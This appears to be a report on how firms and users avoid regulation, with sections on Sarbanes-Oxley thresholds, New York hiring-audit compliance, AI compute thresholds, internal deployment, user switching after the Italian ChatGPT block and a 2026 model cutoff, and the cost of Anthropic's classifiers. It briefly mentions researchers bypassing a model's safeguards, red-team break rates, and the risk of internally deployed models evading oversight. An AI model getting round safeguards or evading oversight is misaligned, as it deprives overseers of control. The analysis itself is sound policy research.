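The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, requires an outside auditor to check a listed company's internal financial controls. A company's public float is the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold. Companies with a public float below $75 million have never had to comply with this requirement.

Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, estimated how many companies stayed below the $75 million line. He took floats between $50 million and $150 million from annual filings for 1993 to 2015 and sorted them into groups $1 million wide. He then fitted a smooth curve to the groups, leaving out those from $66 million to $83 million, where companies might be reacting to the rule, and extended the curve across the gap. The curve shows how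 many companies would be near the line without the rule, assuming companies far from the line don't react to it and nothing else changes at $75 million.

From 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 yearly observations between $66 million and $75 million, and the filings contained 151 more. The curve predicted an average of about 125 observations per $1 million group, so the excess equaled about 1.2 groups (151 / 125). This means that companies near the $75 million threshold reduced their float by up to about $1.2 million. Dharmapala found no excess before 2003, which supports his method, and almost none after 2009.

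About 12 more companies a year fall just below the threshold than would without avoidance. Most of the companies just below it would have been there anyway, so the exemption itself left far more companies without this audit than avoidance did.

A small excess could mean that the audits were cheap, or that companies found it hard to control their float. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, tried to separate these explanations. They found more companies than expected just below three thresholds in American securities rules, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, and concluded that companies stayed below mainly by replacing shares with debt. If a company takes on too much debt to avoid a rule, the rule must cost it at least as much as the extra debt does. Using other research on the cost of too much debt, they estimated that the disclosure and control rules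 cost the median company a total of 4.1% of its market value.

Dharmapala doubts that the burden is so large. His figures aren't directly comparable with those of Ewens and colleagues, since his study covers one threshold and theirs adds up several sets of rules. But their estimate also relies on borrowed figures for the cost of debt. The two studies agree on the trend. Ewens and colleagues found that total costs rose in the first few years after the Act and then declined, and the pile-up at $75 million had nearly vanished by 2010.

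Other research summarised by Dharmapala found that companies below the threshold also cut investment, paid out more to shareholders and reported worse news in the quarter that determined their float, but Ewens and colleagues found no change in operations. If the research Dharmapala summarises is right, some companies gave up real investment to avoid an audit.

### New York City's law on hiring software

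A legal definition is harder to study than a size threshold, because outsiders often can't tell whether a firm falls within it. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to commission a yearly bias audit of any automated hiring tool the law covers, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the test, and don't have to report the answer.

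Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers for the required bias audits and notices. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Wright and colleagues call this outcome "null compliance" because missing documents don't show whether an employer is breaking the law, using a tool that falls outside the definition, or not using such a tool at all. The 18 employers with audits would be nearly half of those using covered tools if only 40 used them, but fewer than one in twenty if all 391 did.

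Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The ratio is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group, and American employers have long treated a figure below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the good results, since an employer with a poor result can decide that the law doesn't apply. But the tools may simply have performed well.

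Official findings suggest that enforcement did little to discourage this. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years, and that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for repeat violations, or more than $500,000 over a year, but employers that expected no one to check would have had little reason to fear them.

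The EU AI Act also relies on definitions and exemptions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* predicts that some firms will find lawful ways around parts of the Act, though it found little documented avoidance by mid-2025.

### Computing thresholds

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the American states' threshold of 10^26 serve as rough measures of how capable a model will be. No one can test a model before it exists, but a developer can estimate its computation in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 8.6 × 10^25, which is well above the EU's threshold and slightly below California's.

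In the EU, passing 10^25 only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses none despite its size. The Commission can also impose the stricter duties on a smaller model that it considers just as capable, so staying slightly below the threshold doesn't guarantee avoiding them. California's definition has no such flexibility.

No public evidence shows that a developer has built a model to stay below either threshold. The closest case is Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, reported in February 2025 that the company had told him it would not count as a 10^26 model. But a month earlier President Trump had revoked the federal order that used that figure, and California had not yet passed SB 53, so Anthropic had no American duty of this kind to avoid. Around the same time, DeepSeek's V3 model competed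 with larger Western models, though Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. American export controls limited the Chinese company's access to chips, which gave it a strong reason to use less computing power regardless of the EU's rules.

The bunching method can't settle the question because it needs hundreds of firms and a reliable measure of size. Probably only about a dozen developers have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, and most don't publish how much computation they used. California also has no register of the companies its law covers (Kwon and Casper 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*), so the state has to work out which developers are above the threshold. New York will require large developers to identify themselves, but the French experience suggests that a regulator should also check the numbers they report.

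California's $500 million revenue threshold can discourage developers from growing just past it. In the earlier example, a developer that started with no compliance staff would pay $25 million a year once it crossed the threshold. If it keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it needs another $250 million in revenue to recover that cost. Until its revenue reaches $750 million, it earns less than it did just below the threshold. If it already does most of the required work and pays only $10 million, it recovers the cost at $600 million. A slow-growing company might stay below the threshold for this reason, but one whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $500 million to $750 million in about seven months.

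Better training methods weaken a fixed computing threshold even if no one tries to avoid it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months at that rate. At that pace, a capability that required 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would require only 10^25 by about April 2028, and a new model with that capability would fall outside California's law. The halving time could be five to fourteen months, so the tenfold reduction could take from about a year and a half to four years.

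The leading developers will probably remain covered, because they tend to spend such savings on stronger models. The companies that fall outside the law are those a few years behind, which can then build what was recently a frontier model without a frontier developer's duties. More computation also doesn't always produce a stronger model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more of its effort into training after the initial run.

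The European Commission can change its threshold, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. A lower threshold would cover the efficient models but also more small developers.

### Using a model without releasing it

A developer can also use a model only within the company, without selling it, which is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. They argue that internal use can be riskier than a public release. Staff may use versions without the usual refusals, and the models may be able to read private code, start training runs or direct other models. But the public can't misuse a model it can't access, so k, the relative risk of the less scrutinised activity, could be above 1 for accidents and loss of control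 but below 1 for public misuse.

Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, the California and New York laws, and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They found gaps in what the rules cover, when companies must reassess a model, and what regulators can see.

It is often unclear whether laws cover models used only inside a company. California and New York define deployment as giving a model to someone outside the company, so the public report is due only on release. They also require a large developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but don't define the word. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market, although an explanatory passage suggests that building a model into a working system counts.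 Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internal use but note that the boundaries are untested. The federal bill would have banned some deployments but defined deployment as release outside the company, so it included no penalty for a model kept in-house.

Reassessment suits products with distinct versions better than models that change every day. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January and then trains it daily on its own code. By March the model could be much more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to report and may judge each day's change too small.

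Regulators also see much less of internal use. A released model attracts users, researchers and journalists who notice problems, while information about an internal one comes almost entirely from the developer. California receives only summaries of internal risk assessments, without the test data, and has no independent way of checking them. (Illinois's outside audits, which begin in 2028, could supply some of the missing checks for developers covered there.)

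| Internal use | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Published framework must cover it, including the risk of a model evading oversight | Companies that sign the Code assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release |
| Regular information for the regulator | Confidential summaries, every three months by default | A general safety framework; the detailed report is due only when the model goes on the market |
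| Changes to the model | Developer sets its own criteria for new disclosures | New evaluations after certain changes, such as more computing power or wider access to tools |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Report serious incidents at any stage of the model's life |

California also protects employees who report serious risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report them. Those employees may be the only people able to tell the state that a summary is wrong.

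No one has measured whether oversight costs lead developers to keep models in-house. The nearest parallel is a company that avoids securities rules by never listing its shares. Ewens and colleagues estimated that removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have raised the yearly chance that a venture-backed company went public after 2000 from 0.95% to 1.4%. That is an increase of about half, but it explains only 7.4% of the fall in listings since before 2000, so most companies that stayed private had other reasons.

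Documentation costs alone would rarely stop a developer from releasing a profitable model. In the earlier example of a model that adds $1 billion a year in sales, $25 million in compliance costs is 2.5% of those sales, and a large developer in California would owe much of that even if it never released the model. A rule that makes developers wait several weeks before release would have a stronger effect. The developer would lose sales but could keep using the model in-house, including to build the next one. Unless the rule also covers internal use, the developer's staff could use the model for weeks before it passes the tests required for public release.

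## Users who switch when a system is restricted

When a government restricts an AI system, the developer may comply while its customers switch to a different system, which is leakage from the demand side. Customers can usually switch much more easily than companies can relocate, since a programmer whose software calls one model over the internet may only have to change a setting to call another.

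The risk depends on where users go. Some keep using the restricted system through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. The developer can still monitor them. Others move to a competitor, whose safeguards may be better or worse. If users instead download an open-weight model and run it themselves, no company can see what they do with it.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

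Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it began.

Italy's block on ChatGPT had no significant effect on Italian GitHub users' overall output, though they resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 2 percentage points more likely to do productive work on a given day, up from 23%, possibly because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down. After Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for the many outcomes they tested, only two results remained significant at the 5% level, both about newer users' accepted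 code.

Their first draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. The 2024 version replaces that finding, so the 50% figure is not good evidence that the block reduced output.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, did find a productivity loss of 8.7% in the first week. They looked at that week separately because users who get around a block make its effect look smaller. For example, if a quarter of the affected users had kept their access, the loss among the rest would have been 8.7 / 0.75, or 11.6%.

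Many Italians at least looked for a way around the ChatGPT block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Google searches about VPNs in Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. On the first working day after the block began, Italian searches were 52 points higher than the control on Google's 100-point index, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. Neither measure covers programmers specifically, and a search index can't show how many people got around the block.

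The GitHub studies also don't show how many users switched to another system. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy. Unchanged output could mean that programmers moved to Copilot, that they used a VPN, or that ChatGPT had not been helping them much.

Research on financial markets gives a better indication that some people simply stopped using AI. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% while ChatGPT was blocked. That seems very large for the temporary loss of a four-month-old product, so investors may also have been worried about further restrictions. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, focuses on financial analysts. Using software that detects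 AI-written text, it found that Italian analysts used less AI during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. The software should also detect text from other chatbots, or from ChatGPT used through a VPN, so if the detection was reliable, leakage among these analysts was well below 100%.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign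 employees in the United States.

The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off all Fable 5 users, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

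On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the cutoff began.

The order applied based on the user's nationality, so it was neither location-based nor market-based. It also treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said the opposite about cloud software in three earlier opinions, and that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

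Austria proposed that the EU host Anthropic. That would not have freed the two existing models, because sending them to Europe would itself have been an export that needed a licence. (A later section covers how far a country's rules follow a company abroad.)

### Where Fable 5's users went

The best usage data come from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to a proposed code change naming the model that helped write it. Hua counted these lines before, during and after the cutoff.

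While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the group's Claude-marked changes named it. During the cutoff, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best available model. Opus 4.8's share before the cutoff was at most 17.7%, so it rose by at least 56.9 percentage points, about 70% of the 81.4 that Fable 5 lost. Most of the work Hua could see therefore moved to a weaker model from the same company.

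That figure leaves out anyone who moved to another company's tool. Only 84 of the 253 programmers who were active during the cutoff marked any work as Claude's. The share of the group's changes marked as Claude's fell from 16.5% in Fable 5's first three days to 6.7% during the cutoff, the same as before the model came out. The programmers seem more likely to have returned to their old habits than to have left Anthropic, but the unmarked changes could have been made with any tool or none.

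Switching seems to have done little harm to these programmers' work. They proposed 4.8 changes per person per day before the release, 5.0 during the cutoff and 5.2 afterwards. Projects accepted a similar share of their changes with and without Fable 5, although this is a weak test of quality because the programmers approved nearly all of their own work.

Many didn't go back at once. In the two weeks after access returned, only 26.9% of the group's marked changes named Fable 5. One possible reason is a new safety filter, which Anthropic said would block more harmless coding requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had also limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 and then begun charging extra for it, and had just released another model, Sonnet 5. Hua's data can't separate the filter's effect from those of price and competition.

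### Chinese open-weight models

Some commentators expected the directive to send customers to Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off once people have downloaded them. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 within days of the cutoff. The company's shares rose more than 30% in a day, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*.

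The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, tracked each company's weekly share of tokens, the units of text that models process, and concluded that GLM had taken business from Anthropic. The article's figures show a different pattern when grouped by country.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens, June 2026 | 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 9–15 June, release and cutoff | 23–29 June, during the cutoff |
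|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 59.1% |

Z.ai gained less than the other four Chinese companies lost. The five companies' combined share fell from 67.6% in the week of the cutoff to 65.8% two weeks later, so the figures show no general rush to Chinese models. Anthropic processed about 5% fewer tokens in the last week of June than in the week it released Fable 5, but more than in the week before the release.

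The data are also rough. The shares add up to almost 100% in the first two columns but only 95% in the last. The zeros for GLM can't be right, because the article's daily figures for an older GLM model imply a share of 1 to 2%. Correcting for the missing 5% would raise the Chinese companies' final share to about 69%, which is still only a small increase.

The shift towards Chinese models began months before the directive. Quartz (2026) reported that American companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Price was the main attraction. Gordon reported that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to reduce costs (Fortune, 2026).

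Token counts also overstate how much business the cheap models have taken. Fortune reported that by August, Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of all spending there. Customers who pay that much more per token probably need something the cheaper models don't provide.

No public data track individual customers switching from Fable 5 to other companies' models, so nobody can calculate a leakage rate for the directive. OpenRouter mainly serves developers who already switch between models easily, so its figures probably overstate how quickly a large company with a single supplier would switch.

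The relative risk, k, may have been high for the customers who did leave for open-weight models. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities that had prompted the directive. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the cutoff didn't keep that ability from anyone. Anthropic also filtered requests to Fable 5 and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, but neither safeguard applies to a person running an open-weight model on their own computer. For more advanced hacking, k could be below 1, because Mythos 5 was much more capable than the alternatives.

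### From a ban to a lighter rule

Italy and the United States cut off access completely, whereas most oversight rules leave a system available at a somewhat higher price. If testing and reporting duties raise a model's price by 2%, and each 1% rise in price reduces usage by 2%, the model loses 4% of its usage, compared with all of it under a ban. The amount of activity that moves during a ban is therefore an upper bound on how much would move under a lighter rule of similar length.

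The bound doesn't hold for a permanent rule. A company that loses a model for 19 days may wait for it to return, but one that expects to lose it for good will rebuild its software around another. The bound doesn't apply to k either, because a ban pushes out every user, including those who don't mind oversight, while a monitoring rule mainly pushes out those who object to being monitored. Most of those who object may have ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, but people planning misuse also have a reason to leave. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that keeping data for 30 days had "real costs" with customers, but it didn't say how many had left.

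Customers also have fewer alternatives when a restriction covers several suppliers. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, during the cutoff, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Fable 5's users could still switch to older American models or Chinese ones, but most couldn't switch to GPT-5.6.

### Unapproved AI use at work

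Employers restrict AI systems too, and their staff can respond by using personal accounts. Surveys suggest this is common. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees who used AI at work said they had broken company policy in doing so, for example by putting sensitive information into public tools. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG, just over half of workers said they would use AI tools without their employer's authorisation.

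In Microsoft's 2025 survey of British employees, about seven in ten had used consumer AI tools that their employer had not approved. Just over a quarter gave the lack of an approved tool as a reason, while a larger group said they were used to these tools from their private lives. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it benefits from concern about unapproved ones.

These surveys don't show that restrictions cause unapproved use. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees, 40 of whom use a public chatbot. One company allows it. The other bans it, and 10 employees carry on in secret. A survey would find no unapproved use at the first company and 10% at the second, which makes the ban look harmful even though it cut chatbot use by three-quarters. The leakage rate is 0.25 (10 of 40 users), so the ban increases total risk only if secret use is more than four times as risky as open use.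 Secret use might be that much riskier when it involves confidential data, because the employer can no longer check what staff upload.

Causation can also run the other way, since some employers ban a tool after discovering that staff have put company secrets into it. Banks and hospitals may have strict rules because their data are sensitive, and their staff may report more violations because they know the rules better. A more convincing study would track AI use through network records at the same companies before and after a ban, and compare them with similar companies that changed nothing. Those records would still miss chatbot use on employees' own phones.

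## Cheaper compliance and the Porter hypothesis

Firms can avoid the cost of a rule by moving, withdrawing or staying below a threshold, but they have less reason to do so if they find a cheaper way to comply. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School went further in 1991, arguing that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive.

Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, developed this into the Porter hypothesis. They argued that well-designed standards can prompt innovations that offset part of the cost of complying, and sometimes more than all of it. Some innovations only make it cheaper to deal with pollution. Others also improve the product or how a firm makes it, and these are the ones that can leave the firm better off than it would be without the rule.

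### Why firms would miss a saving

Porter and van der Linde relied on company case studies. When federal and state rules forced Dow Chemical to close some wastewater ponds, it redesigned the production process that generated the wastewater. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.

Other cases are weaker evidence than they look. A 3M plant spent $60,000 to switch a tablet coating from solvent to water, which saved $15,000 a year in solvent and made $180,000 of pollution-control equipment unnecessary. But 3M would have needed that equipment only because of pollution rules. Without them, it would have been spending $60,000 to save $15,000 a year, and a sensible manager might turn down a four-year payback. Unlike Dow, which found a profit it had overlooked, 3M found a cheaper way to comply.

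Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, that such offsets are special cases and are tiny compared with the cost of pollution control. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they put American spending on pollution control in 1992 at $102 billion and the offsets at less than $2 billion. The offset estimate probably misses savings that took years to appear, but offsets would have to be about fifty times larger than estimated to cover the cost.

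The theoretical objection is that a profit-seeking firm would already have made these savings. Porter and van der Linde answered that real firms have limited attention and incomplete information. Their best evidence was Green Lights, a voluntary programme in which the Environmental Protection Agency advised firms on efficient lighting. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades paid for themselves within two years, yet firms made them only after joining. However, Green Lights gave advice and imposed no requirement, so it also suggests that a government can sometimes help firms find savings without a rule.

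*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviews more formal explanations. One is that managers may exaggerate the cost of a profitable change to their superiors for their own gain, or may put the change off because the trouble comes now and the benefit later, an option that a rule takes away.

Another explanation is that competitors copy each other's research. Suppose that each of two firms can spend 10 on research that produces a benefit of 16, half of which goes to the other firm. Neither invests, because each would spend 10 to gain 8, whatever the other does. If a rule makes both invest, each spends 10 and gains 16, 8 from its own research and 8 from its competitor's, so both end up 6 better off.

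The third explanation is that customers lack information. If they can't tell clean products from dirty ones, they won't pay extra for the clean ones, and firms stop making them. A labelling rule lets the cleaner firms charge more. AI customers also have trouble judging how safe a system is, so a disclosure rule that hurts a developer with bad test results could help one with good results.

### Three versions and the evidence for each

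Jaffe and Palmer (1997) split the hypothesis into three claims:

- The weak version is that regulation leads firms to innovate, whether or not the innovation pays.
- The narrow version is that flexible rules, such as taxes or limits on emissions, produce more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.
- The strong version is that the innovation saves firms more than the rule costs them.

The weak version has held up well. Jaffe and Palmer found that a 1% rise in pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.15% rise in research spending but no significant change in the total number of patents. Ambec and colleagues report that studies counting only environmental patents find an increase. For example, when the United States, Germany and Japan tightened their limits on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, patents for the relevant controls rose sharply in each country. Firms seem to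 invent what they need for compliance without becoming more inventive overall.

The evidence for the narrow version is thinner but mostly favourable. Sweden began charging for nitrogen oxide emissions in 1992. A study of 114 combustion plants found that they made large emission cuts over the next few years at little or no cost, mainly by learning to run their equipment better. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2011) also found more innovation under standards that specify a result than under standards that specify a technology.

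Lanoie and colleagues tested the strong version too, using a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries. Companies that reported stricter rules innovated more, and that innovation improved their business performance. But the rules also hurt performance directly, and the gains from innovation offset only part of that loss.

The survey covered a single point in time, so it may have missed gains from innovation that take years to appear. An earlier study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, also led by Lanoie, found that stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year and raised it slightly in the second. Larger gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the initial loss. Ambec and colleagues knew of no other study that had followed the effect over several years, so the result needs to be replicated.

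Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole regions or countries than in studies of firms or industries, which they consider consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis.

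That pattern could also reflect leakage rather than innovation, because a country's average productivity can rise when its oldest plants close or move abroad. Ambec and colleagues describe a model in which a pollution tax raises average productivity in this way while lowering profits. Researchers would also find an insignificant result if the rules cost too little to affect competitiveness, as Ederington and colleagues found for most industries.

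### Sulphur dioxide and cheap coal

Supporters of flexible regulation often cite the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain and which began operating in 1995. The government gave power plants a fixed number of emission permits, which they could use, sell or save. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though coal plants generated 25% more electricity. Estimates of the system's savings compared with a conventional rule range from 15% to 90%, and it cost substantially less than forecast before it began.

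Much of this was unrelated to the permit market. Congress deregulated the railways between 1976 and 1980, and the price of carrying coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest then fell by more than half. That coal is low in sulphur and cheap to mine. Some plants would have switched to it even without a limit on emissions, and emissions from the plants the programme later covered were already falling from 1985 to 1993.

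Railway deregulation produced about a third of the early cut in emissions, measured in tonnes, and the permit programme produced the rest. Nobody has divided the cost savings as precisely. Schmalensee and Stavins credit innovation with part of the gap between forecast and actual costs but call the switch to low-sulphur coal a major factor. Resources' *Regulating in the Dark* attributes most of the gap to the railways.

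Two details make it hard to separate innovation from luck. Power companies found cheap ways to adapt boilers designed for a different kind of coal, and this innovation made the cheap transport worth more. The form of the rule also mattered. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) points out that cheaper coal would have reduced the cost of a conventional rule as well. Schmalensee and Stavins accept this, but note that a rule requiring every plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, might have kept plants from using the cheaper coal instead.

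A regulator therefore can't take credit whenever a rule turns out cheaper than forecast. The Clean Power Plan, which the Obama administration issued in 2015 to limit carbon emissions from power plants, is an even clearer example. Estimates of its cost fell significantly, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before any plant had to meet its limits, so the plan can hardly have caused much of that drop.

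### An AI safeguard that became cheaper

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have the best-documented cost trend of any AI safeguard. These smaller AI models read a conversation with the main model and block attempts to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made the system refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests.

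A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported about 1% extra computing and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless requests. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay an extra $237 million for the first version and about $10 million for the second. The second version would refuse about 500 of every million harmless requests, down from 3,800.

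The new system also appears harder to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. A rate based on a single weakness is imprecise, but the saving doesn't seem to have come from weaker protection.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain where the saving came from. They first made the safeguard more expensive, by having a single, larger classifier read each answer together with the question that prompted it. They then cut its cost in several steps. Applying their ratios to the original 23.7% gives a rough breakdown:

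| Change | Effect on cost | Extra computing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | | 23.7% |
| Larger classifier reads question and answer together | × 1.5 | 35.6% |
| Newer underlying model and more efficient software | ÷ 3 | 11.9% |
| Cheaper classifier screens everything and passes on about a tenth | ÷ 1.8 | 6.6% |
| Simple probes reuse the main model's own internal calculations | ÷ 8 | 0.8% |

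The final figure is close to Anthropic's 1%, so the two accounts agree.

Most of the threefold saving in the third row would have come anyway, because Anthropic builds more efficient models to sell them, and a safeguard that runs on such a model benefits too. The saving is also close to the factor of about 2.8 that a year of the algorithmic progress described earlier would produce, although that figure is for training models, not running them. With this saving alone, the larger classifier would still have added about 12%.

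The remaining saving, a factor of about 14, came from techniques that a company would develop only if it was paying to run such a safeguard. No law required Anthropic to run one. Sharma and colleagues worked under the company's voluntary policy for managing the risks of more capable models. The case is evidence that a firm committed to a costly safeguard will look hard for ways to make it cheaper. This is the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, applied to a voluntary commitment instead of a regulation. A legal requirement would probably have a similar effect, at least on a company with comparable research staff.

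This result does not support the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, because the classifiers still add a 1% cost and Anthropic has not shown that customers pay more for a model that has them. A single safeguard, measured by the company that built it, also can't establish a general trend. Costs can rise when harmful requests are harder to recognise. Fable 5's new safety filter has this problem, because code that finds a vulnerability can look the same whether the person asking wants to fix it or exploit it.

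Competitors can copy much of this work because Anthropic has published its methods. Under the copying explanation, this gives any one company a reason to underinvest in cheaper safeguards, and it is one reason a rule covering all of them could be worthwhile. Copying also gives developers outside the rule a cheaper safeguard, which reduces the risk of leaked activity.

### Automating the paperwork

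AI can also do compliance work. Ohm (2025) argues in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will bring the cost of most compliance close to zero, using the EU AI Act as the main example. Most of the Act's duties involve reading long texts, summarising datasets, writing technical documentation and preparing instructions or training for staff, all of which language models do well. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* also predicts this automation.

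Ohm counts only paperwork and due diligence, though, not the cost of changing a product to meet a rule. Neither the classifiers nor sales lost to a delay would count. Ohm also expects some of this work to be hard to automate, such as reviews that a rule requires a board or committee to carry out, and duties that nobody can interpret with confidence.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, are more cautious. They expect AI to run many safety tests, write transparency reports and watch for incidents. But it can't guard a data centre, replace people where a test depends on human creativity, or shorten a waiting period, such as the six months a rule might require before a developer releases a model's parameters.

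Neither essay measures how much compliance costs have fallen. Ohm cites reports that Meta plans to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, but that figure doesn't show how much money automation would save or whether the automated assessments would be as good. Vendors have sold compliance software to banks for years, yet complying with financial-crime rules still cost an estimated $61 billion in the United States and Canada in 2024. That estimate comes from a company that sells such software, and costs might have been higher without the software.

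In Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, people spent 1,700 hours trying to break the newest system, while AI graded the answers they extracted. Those hours would cost $425,000 at $250 an hour, the rate implied by the $500,000 compliance salaries assumed earlier. That is a small amount for a frontier developer, but roughly a fifth of the yearly revenue of the one-product supplier in the earlier example.

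Suppose that AI can do 60% of that supplier's compliance work at a tenth of the present cost. The yearly cost falls from €300,000 to

300,000 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = €138,000,

or 6.9% of revenue instead of 15%. Even if the AI were free, the supplier would still pay €120,000, so the work that AI can't do matters more than the price of the AI.

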